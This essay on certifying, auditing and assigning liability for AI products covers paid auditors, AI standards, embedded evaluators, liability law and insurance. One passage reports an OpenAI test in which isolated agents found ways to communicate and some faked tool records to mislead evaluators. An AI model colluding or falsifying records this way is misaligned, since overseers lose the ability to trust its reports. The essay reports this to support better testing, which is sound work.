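Websites pay for trust seals to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared sites that had a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other popular sites. Using ratings from a service that looked for spam, malicious downloads and similar abuses, Edelman found that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of those without it. Disreputable sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out. Sites with a Better Business Bureau seal, which was harder to get, did not show this pattern.

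The comparison is a little unfair to TRUSTe because its seal covered privacy policies rather than spam, though visitors could easily read the seal as a general endorsement. The Federal Trade Commission later said that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual re-check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The emissions standard was good, but this arrangement gave garages an incentive to be lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The state capped the price of a test, so a garage that wanted more business could offer leniency instead of a discount. Drivers wanted a pass rather than information, and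 the pollution mostly harmed other people. The study did not assign competitors at random, but the pattern of lost customers makes differences between neighbourhoods an unlikely explanation.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that it had no permission to use. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that PIP paid, had certified PIP's quality system under European law. According to the EU's Court of Justice, its inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. They never examined the implants or the business records that might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. The court ruled in 2017 that EU law had not required routine surprise visits, so the tester could follow the rules and still miss the fraud.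 TÜV Rheinland stayed in business, although French courts later held it partly liable.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software reacted to a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees who did certification work said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

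The FAA had long delegated certification work to manufacturers, and US airlines had an excellent safety record for years under that system. It had a good reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's own staff did. The AI industry has the same problem, because the people best able to test a frontier model often work for the company that built it.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

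An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make paid auditors honest. The state required heavily polluting factories to send in an annual audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories over two years. For those factories:

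1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The other factories kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit.

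Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts. Many of the auditing firms worked under both systems, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could fine or close them.

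AI testing could copy the repeat measurements with little effort. Suppose a tester claims to have found no failures in 3,000 trials of an agent that really fails 1% of the time. A second tester who runs 300 fresh trials has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable models and they specialise in different risks. It would be easier for ordinary products such as customer-service agents, which many firms could learn to test.

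### What AI certificates check

The best-known certificate for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and records. A company that followed and documented its procedures could hold this certificate and still sell an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong. TÜV Rheinland had likewise certified PIP's quality system. Good management probably makes failures rarer, but a buyer can't learn from the certificate how often a particular product fails.

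AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes closer to what buyers need. It requires outside tests for invented answers and unsafe use of tools, and the company behind it also offers insurance for agents. Avani Desai, head of the assessment firm Schellman, reports in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the American accountants' institute and AIUC have begun to offer the certificate together with SOC 2, in a package that includes technical tests every quarter. SOC 2 is an examination of a company's controls, such as those for security. Many business customers already refuse to buy software without a SOC 2 report, so some buyers are likely to act on the new certificate. Sellers still pay for it, and Schellman sells such services.

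The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, so the act's standard covers reliability. But for most systems on the high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and the act does not require certification by an outsider.

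Outside testers mainly assess AI when it is part of a product that already needs outside testing, such as a medical device. These testers are companies like the one that certified PIP, and the manufacturer still chooses and pays them. After the PIP scandal, however, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices and now requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the technical standards were late, the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hospital that buys a system now may therefore wait more than a year for even the provider's own formal assessment.

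### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have promised outside auditors for their most advanced models. They did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

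- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

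The controls concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. The last of these matters to ordinary buyers, who need limits on how badly an agent can fail, but none of the controls would measure how often an airline's agent gets refunds wrong. Desai observes that the accord does not specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. An auditor might examine controls that it had helped to design.

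The reports go to the company's board, so customers may learn only that every signatory has an auditor. In that case, the audit cannot help them choose between providers, although it may still help a board that wants to know about problems.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining only the finished model misses too much. Some of the worst failures can occur while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it supplies such evaluators, but the PIP breast implant fraud supports it, because inspectors would probably have found the fraud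 if they had looked at purchasing records.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The update says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR has other funding, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

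Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a large consultancy, to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better than paying an evaluator directly, and the Gujarat experiment supports that view. The fee can hardly matter to a company of Accenture's size, but the money Accenture earns by helping companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, might matter.

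Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. In the first assessment, which estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR was free to tell them about this limitation, whereas PIP's customers could not have learned of a similar one from a certificate.

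Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says plainly that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has no fee to lose, but it could lose its access, and without access it has nothing to report. This threat is weaker than it looks because expelling a well-known evaluator would draw news coverage.

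OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that the company has given access to four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months looking for models that try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo has negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

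OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but thinks it may satisfy the accord. If it does, the accord requires less than OpenAI, one of its signatories, had already offered.

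These evaluators mainly investigate whether advanced models are dangerous, and none of them issues a certificate. A buyer of customer-service software will learn little from their work about everyday failures, except those that involve deception, as when an agent hides that it could not finish a task.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system between industry self-regulation and direct regulation by the state. Hadfield is one of the three researchers who made the case in 2019 that competition could erode AI safety, and Clark works at Anthropic. Under their plan:

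1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The government audits the regulators and sets rules to keep competition between them honest.

The private regulators can choose their own methods. One that supervises banks, for example, might build software that samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems handled them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools than governments could build themselves. They also think legislatures cannot write technical rules fast enough, and that leaving standards to industry lets private companies make decisions that voters should control.

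The obvious objection is that New York's garages were also licensed private inspectors competing for customers who had to use one of them, and competition made them lenient. To deter this, the proposal would have the government revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fail to achieve the required outcome. That could work for car crashes, which people report and count. But if the outcome is the share of legal memos that miss a relevant case, the government would have to check memos, and would face the same costs as any buyer. The plan could assign regulators at random, as in Gujarat, but companies would then no longer choose among them, which would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve the tools.

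Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case. These markets probably work best where failures are easy to count but hard to prevent, because the government can then judge results without understanding the methods.

### Certifying a product that changes every month

An AI agent may run on a new model a month after passing a test, whereas a toaster stays the same until it wears out. If the model changed every month, quarterly retests would leave customers with an untested version two months in three. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, a US advocacy group, Depp argues that no finite test can certify such a system as safe and that governments should not require approval before release.

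Outside testers of AI systems, unlike testers of household appliances, have to consider that the product may alter the test results. Some of the evidence for this comes from a test OpenAI ran in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and some looked for ways to alter the records that evaluators would inspect. Investigators found successfully faked tool records in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

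Depp prefers the approach used in drug manufacturing, where companies must keep checking their production process after sales begin. The comparison supports continuous checks but does not rule out a test before sale, since the FDA requires both. A finite test can show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 typical tasks, which is what most buyers want to know, though it cannot prove that the agent will never fail.

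A certificate could apply to one dated version of a model, which the buyer would keep using until the tester had passed the next one. Many providers already let business customers stay on a fixed version for a while. For open-weight models, the cheap audits that detect swapped models could confirm that the provider is running the certified version. The buyer would get improvements a few weeks late, and security fixes may also be delayed.

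Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider described them in the original assessment. The FDA similarly lets makers of medical devices that use AI state in advance what they will change and how they will test each change. Advance approval suits a tool that reads scans and periodically learns from new images, but it suits a general-purpose model less well because one update can affect everything the model does, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed.

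Testers could recheck an updated agent more cheaply by comparing its results with the previous version's. Suppose a tester has already checked an agent's work on 3,000 cases and runs the new version on the same ones. If the outcome differs in 2% of them, a person needs to examine only 60 cases, which takes 5 hours instead of 250. The cases have to stay secret, or the provider could train the model on them. An agent whose answers vary from run to run will also produce many differences unrelated to the update, so it would cost more to certify.

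The tester could also check a random sample of real work, such as 100 tasks a day across all the deployers that use an agent. If an update raised failures from 1 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000, the tester would notice within days and could suspend the certificate. A rise to 2 in 1,000 would be much harder to detect. Telling that rate apart from 1 in 1,000 requires 23,500 cases, which would take nearly eight months to collect, and by then the provider would have replaced the model several times.

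## Liability and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that a product causes. Unlike a voluntary certificate, it can work even if buyers ignore it. A provider that has to pay for its agent's failures pays about twice as much if the agent fails twice as often, so it has a reason to test even when customers cannot judge reliability before buying. In the earlier testing-time example, liability raises the share of the harm that the firm bears.

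### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a seller pays for the harm its product causes, no matter how careful the seller was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) showed that either rule can lead a seller to take the right amount of care.

Suppose that an AI agent might cause an accident that would cost its victims $1 million, and that testing makes the accident less likely. In the last column, the court's standard of care is $40,000 of testing.

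| Spending on testing | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Seller's cost without liability | Seller's cost under strict liability | Seller's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $40,000 | 10% | $140,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | 7% | $150,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 | $80,000 |

Spending $40,000 on testing is best for society. Without liability, a seller whose customers cannot see how much it tests will spend nothing, because it cannot charge more for being careful. Under either liability rule, the seller's cheapest choice is to spend $40,000.

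The rules differ in who bears the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the seller bears it and adds it to the price, so even buyers who underestimate the risk pay for it. Under negligence, the victims bear it. The price then leaves out this harm, and buyers who underestimate the risk buy too much of the product.

Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court has to establish only what harm the product caused. Under negligence, the court has to find out how much the seller tested and decide how much testing would have been enough. Nobody has settled how many test runs an airline's refund agent needs. Shavell pointed out that negligence gives sellers no reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe. If courts misjudge care in both directions, sellers may take too much care to avoid being found negligent.

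A victim who expects full compensation has less reason to be careful. Courts can deal with this by refusing to compensate careless victims, such as a clinic that ignored an instruction to check every note.

### Sellers who never have to pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, a problem analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). Suppose the seller in the table owns only $300,000, so that is the most an accident can cost it. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $60,000 if it does not test. If it spends $40,000 on testing, its total expected cost, including the testing, is $70,000, so it does not test.

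Negligence gives the seller a stronger incentive to test here. Spending the same $40,000 on testing frees it from all liability, which would otherwise cost it an expected $60,000. In this example, strict liability no longer gives the seller enough reason to test when it owns less than $400,000, while the threshold under negligence is $200,000. That is an argument for negligence where many sellers are start-ups, provided that courts can judge how much testing is enough.

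A rich provider can pay damages but may never be sued for them. A patient may not discover that software left a drug allergy out of her notes, and a patient who does may decide not to sue. Suppose victims trace half of the accidents to the agent, and 60% of those victims sue and win. The seller then pays for 30% of the harm. Under strict liability, $40,000 of testing saves it only $30,000 in damages, so it does not test. A court could compensate for the missing suits by multiplying damages by 3.3, but an accident would then cost the seller $3.3 million, which fewer sellers could pay.

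Many AI failures cost each victim less than hiring a lawyer would. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Moffatt could bring a claim cheaply through a Canadian online tribunal for small claims, which ruled in 2024 that the airline had been negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Class actions can pool such losses, but many American consumer contracts prohibit them.

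Some harm is too diffuse for anyone to sue over. The legal scholar Noam Kolt cites the manipulation of people's information as an example, and argues that AI companies have little incentive to add safeguards because they do not bear the cost. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing them. These opinions do not measure what developers already pay.

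In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with regulation on four factors, which were whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they cause, whether they might escape a suit, and administrative cost. AI providers usually know more than regulators, which favours liability, but many of their failures would escape it. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally best. A regulator can set a minimum standard for sellers who would never have to pay for harm, and liability can push other sellers above it.

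### An experiment on liability and competition

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compared liability with other remedies in a laboratory market. In the experiment, 936 students played buyers or sellers for 16 rounds. In each round a buyer had a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. A treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. Sellers chose their own prices. A buyer and seller who did not trade got 1.6 points each.

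The researchers switched four conditions on and off, in all 16 combinations:

- liability, which meant that the seller had to solve the problem;
- verifiability, which meant that the seller could not provide the minor treatment and charge for the major one;
- reputation, which meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition, which meant that buyers could choose among four sellers instead of facing one.

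The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved.

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability only | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability only | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

The worst market with liability did much better than the best one without it. In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well in the simplest market, because sellers would have set prices that removed the temptation to cheat, but few sellers set such prices.

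With neither liability nor verifiability, competition cut the average price from 7.1 points to 5.4 and raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 73%. But sellers gave the minor treatment to 73% of the buyers who needed the major one, and the gain from trade did not improve. If a seller always provides the minor treatment, a buyer and seller together make 3 points on average, slightly less than the 3.2 they would get by not trading. Competition did help when sellers had to charge honestly, but the market still achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

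Reputation did little, probably because buyers knew only their own history and learned nothing about a seller's honesty when their problem was minor. A deployer that never shares its failure records with other deployers is in a similar position. Even in the market with none of the four conditions, 27% of sellers still provided the right treatment throughout.

Liability was perfectly enforced in this experiment because the computer did not let sellers provide too little. No seller went bankrupt, and buyers did not need legal help. The results therefore show what full enforcement could achieve, which may be far more than courts achieve. Dulleck and colleagues caution that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets, where a bad result can be difficult to prove and may be partly the buyer's fault.

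### Has product liability made products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, concluded that liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. For every dollar that a victim of a product accident receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell argued that liability adds little because reputation and regulation already make companies careful with such products and insurance compensates many victims.

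They cited studies of three industries in which lawsuits had multiplied:

- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents did not fall any faster.
- A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability. In five case studies, carmakers improved safety mainly because of their reputations and pressure from regulators, though lawsuits may have speeded up some changes.
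- Suits against makers of a childhood vaccine rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed the same.

The vaccine is weaker evidence than it seems because the American companies could not simply have started selling a version with fewer side effects. Japan had switched to one in 1981, but US regulators did not approve such a version until 1991. Polinsky and Shavell also acknowledged that market forces and regulation may be stronger in these industries than in most.

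Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that such limited evidence cannot show that liability has no benefit. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, because the law gives injured people a way to hold a company to account.

Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning implies that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the seller, because they cannot respond by buying elsewhere. It is also stronger for products that are not widely sold, which get less attention from buyers and regulators. A small vendor's tenant-screening tool meets both conditions, while a famous chatbot meets neither when its failures harm its own users. Even then, the argument for leaving the chatbot to the market assumes that someone notices its faults.

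Liability also costs buyers money. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* compares it to an insurance policy that buyers must buy with the product. A shop that only wants cheap translations of its listings would rather pay less and go without the insurance, but a patient might be glad to have it.

### Small aircraft after 1994

American factories made almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, although recessions and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales. One study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that strict liability had increased accidents because it discouraged people from replacing older, more dangerous planes with new ones.

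In 1994, Congress barred most claims against aircraft manufacturers once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely as aircraft passed that age. They suggest that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer count on a claim against the manufacturer, and their evidence on owners' and pilots' behaviour is consistent with this.

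Those aircraft had left the factory 18 years earlier, so the study could not measure whether the threat of lawsuits had led manufacturers to build them better. The result is relevant to AI deployers that control much of the risk, such as a firm that decides whether a programmer reads an agent's code before running it. It is much less relevant to a rejected tenant, who cannot make the screening tool safer. Congress made a similar distinction by letting people who were not aboard the aircraft keep suing.

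### Medical implants and their suppliers

A small American company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from DuPont, a large chemical company. When the implants failed and patients sued, Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. Around the same time, thousands of women sued over silicone breast implants. Several large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

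In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied how liability risk affected patenting of medical implants. After 1990, new implant patents fell by about a third compared with patents on other medical devices. Patents on the implant materials did not fall significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from most suits over implants.

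AI models are like Teflon in that many small companies build products with them. If a start-up's medical agent injures patients and the start-up has no money, the patients have good reason to sue the company that supplied the model. That company might then test the model more thoroughly for medical use, or it might stop serving medical start-ups. The implant study suggests that suppliers pulling out is a real possibility. The study counted patents, however, so it cannot show whether patients lost good implants or avoided bad ones.

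### The EU's new rules

From 9 December 2026, software, including AI, counts as a product under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, manufacturers will be liable for harm from defective products, including psychological harm, regardless of fault. They cannot exclude this liability by contract.

The rule is less strict than the one in the table because the victim must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 tasks may not be defective.

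Few patients could prove a defect in a neural network, but the lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) describe rules in the directive that will help them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, courts can also presume that the product was defective and caused the harm, unless the company shows otherwise. In most countries, a company can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. AI providers are likely to use this defence when a model does something that no known test would have revealed.

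The directive is also relevant to companies that release early and repair later. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates as long as it controls the software.

The biggest gap in the directive is that it doesn't cover financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for these losses. Most of the everyday failures in the earlier examples therefore fall outside the directive.

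| Failure | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A note-writing system leaves out an allergy, and the patient is injured | Yes, if the system was defective and caused the injury |
| A personal assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for the cost of recovering or replacing them |
| An airline's agent wrongly refuses a refund | No, the passenger has only lost money |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No, the directive excludes businesses and their data |
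| A screening tool wrongly rejects a tenant | No, although other laws may apply |

The new rules will also take effect unevenly. They cover only products that come onto the market after 8 December, and each of the 27 member states has to write them into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Lanphear and colleagues found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot sue a private company directly under the directive.

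A separate AI Liability Directive would have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier for people to prove that an AI company or user was at fault, including in discrimination cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act relies mainly on duties and fines and does not compensate the tenant.

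### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often refused to apply it to words and ideas. A mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question. Since August 2025, other families have made similar claims against OpenAI.

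The distinction may be hard to apply to unreliable advice. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the developer's lawyers can argue that the answer is an expression of ideas, while the patient's lawyers can argue that it resulted from poor design and testing. For purely financial losses, US courts usually limit buyers to any remedies their contracts provide.

Plaintiffs have already used anti-discrimination law against some vendors of screening tools. SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. A federal court in California has let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. These laws give vendors a reason to test for bias against protected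 groups, but someone rejected because of a random error would have no claim under them.

### Contracts that leave the risk with the deployer

AI providers' standard contracts usually limit the provider's liability. According to figures a Stanford law project published in 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. A common cap is the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from an AI agent.

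Suppose the airline from the earlier example uses the cheap agent for a million refund requests a year. The airline pays $50,000 for the agent, which fails 20,000 times at a cost of $60 each, or $1.2 million. If the provider's liability is capped at $50,000, it pays at most about 4% of that. If it improves the agent until only 6,000 requests fail, the losses drop to $360,000, but the provider still owes $50,000. Improving the agent doesn't reduce what the provider owes until failures fall below 833 a year. The cap therefore has the same effect on a company worth billions as being judgment-proof would.

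A cap on the provider's liability does less damage if the deployer has to compensate the people it harms. An airline that had to pay passengers in full would choose the more reliable agent, if it could tell which one it was. The airline could also demand a higher cap, and a provider confident in its agent should be willing to offer one. A small clinic, however, rarely has the bargaining power to change a standard contract.

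### Insurers who inspected boilers

Insurance can cover damages that sellers cannot pay, but it can also make sellers careless. If the seller in the first table buys insurance and the insurer cannot see how much it tests, the insurer has to assume it does not test and charge at least $200,000. The seller pays that premium whether it tests or not, so it does not test. If the insurer can verify $40,000 of testing, it can cut the premium to $100,000, which saves the seller at least $60,000 after the cost of testing.

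The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company built its business on such checks. It started in Connecticut in 1866, a year after exploding boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people. The company inspected a boiler before insuring it, returned at intervals, and could withdraw cover if the owner ignored a fault. Much of the premium paid for inspectors rather than claims. Unlike the testers that sellers hire, Hartford lost its own money if it passed a bad boiler.

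It is hard to say how many explosions the inspections prevented, because careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, and boilers improved over the same period. Many owners had no insurance. After an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state introduced compulsory boiler standards, and other states followed.

Boilers suited this business unusually well because inspectors could find corrosion and cracks, and one boiler's explosion did not make another's more likely. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that most insurers do much less to prevent losses, partly because competitors can benefit from safety improvements that one insurer pays for.

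### Exclusions and new policies for AI

Insurers worry that many AI failures could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of an AI error. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will almost never pay more than $14 million in a year. If every firm uses the same model, and a bad update causes this loss at all of them one year in a hundred, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it has to pay $1 billion in the bad year.

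The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability cover. An exclusion gives a large deployer more reason to be careful, because it will pay for failures itself, but a small deployer may go bankrupt and leave the people it harmed uncompensated.

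Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, which now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate combines testing with insurance, much as Hartford did.

In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy for chatbot errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses how well a model performs, and the policy can pay out if the model later gets worse, for example if its share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. This protects a deployer if the provider quietly cuts quality after the sale, but the policy would not cover harm from a chatbot that had always given 85% correct answers.

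## Disclosure rules and penalties for false claims

The simplest remedy for hidden quality would be for sellers to publish how often their products fail. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under favourable conditions, sellers would do this without a law requiring it, because buyers would assume the worst about any seller who didn't.

Suppose three AI tools are worth $100,000, $60,000 and $20,000 a year to a clinic. Clinics know these values but not which tool is which. Each vendor can prove its tool's quality for free, and none can lie.

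1. If all three vendors stay silent, clinics expect average quality and pay $60,000 for any of the tools.
2. The best vendor can get $100,000 by disclosing, so it does.
3. Clinics now know that a silent vendor does not have the best tool, and they pay only $40,000 for the other two. The middle vendor can get $60,000 by disclosing, so it does too.
4. Only the worst vendor is left, and clinics pay it $20,000 whether it discloses or not.

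Economists call this process unravelling. AI providers seldom publish failure rates for everyday tasks, so at least one of the conditions for unravelling must be missing in AI markets.

### What stops the unravelling

If proving quality costs a vendor $25,000 per clinic, the best vendor still discloses. The middle vendor would keep only $35,000 after disclosing but gets $40,000 by staying silent, so disclosure can stop with the best vendor. The worst vendor then also gets $40,000, twice what its tool is worth. A $250,000 test comes to $25,000 per clinic for a vendor with 10 clinics but only $500 for one with 500, so silence is weaker evidence of poor quality from a small vendor than from a large one.

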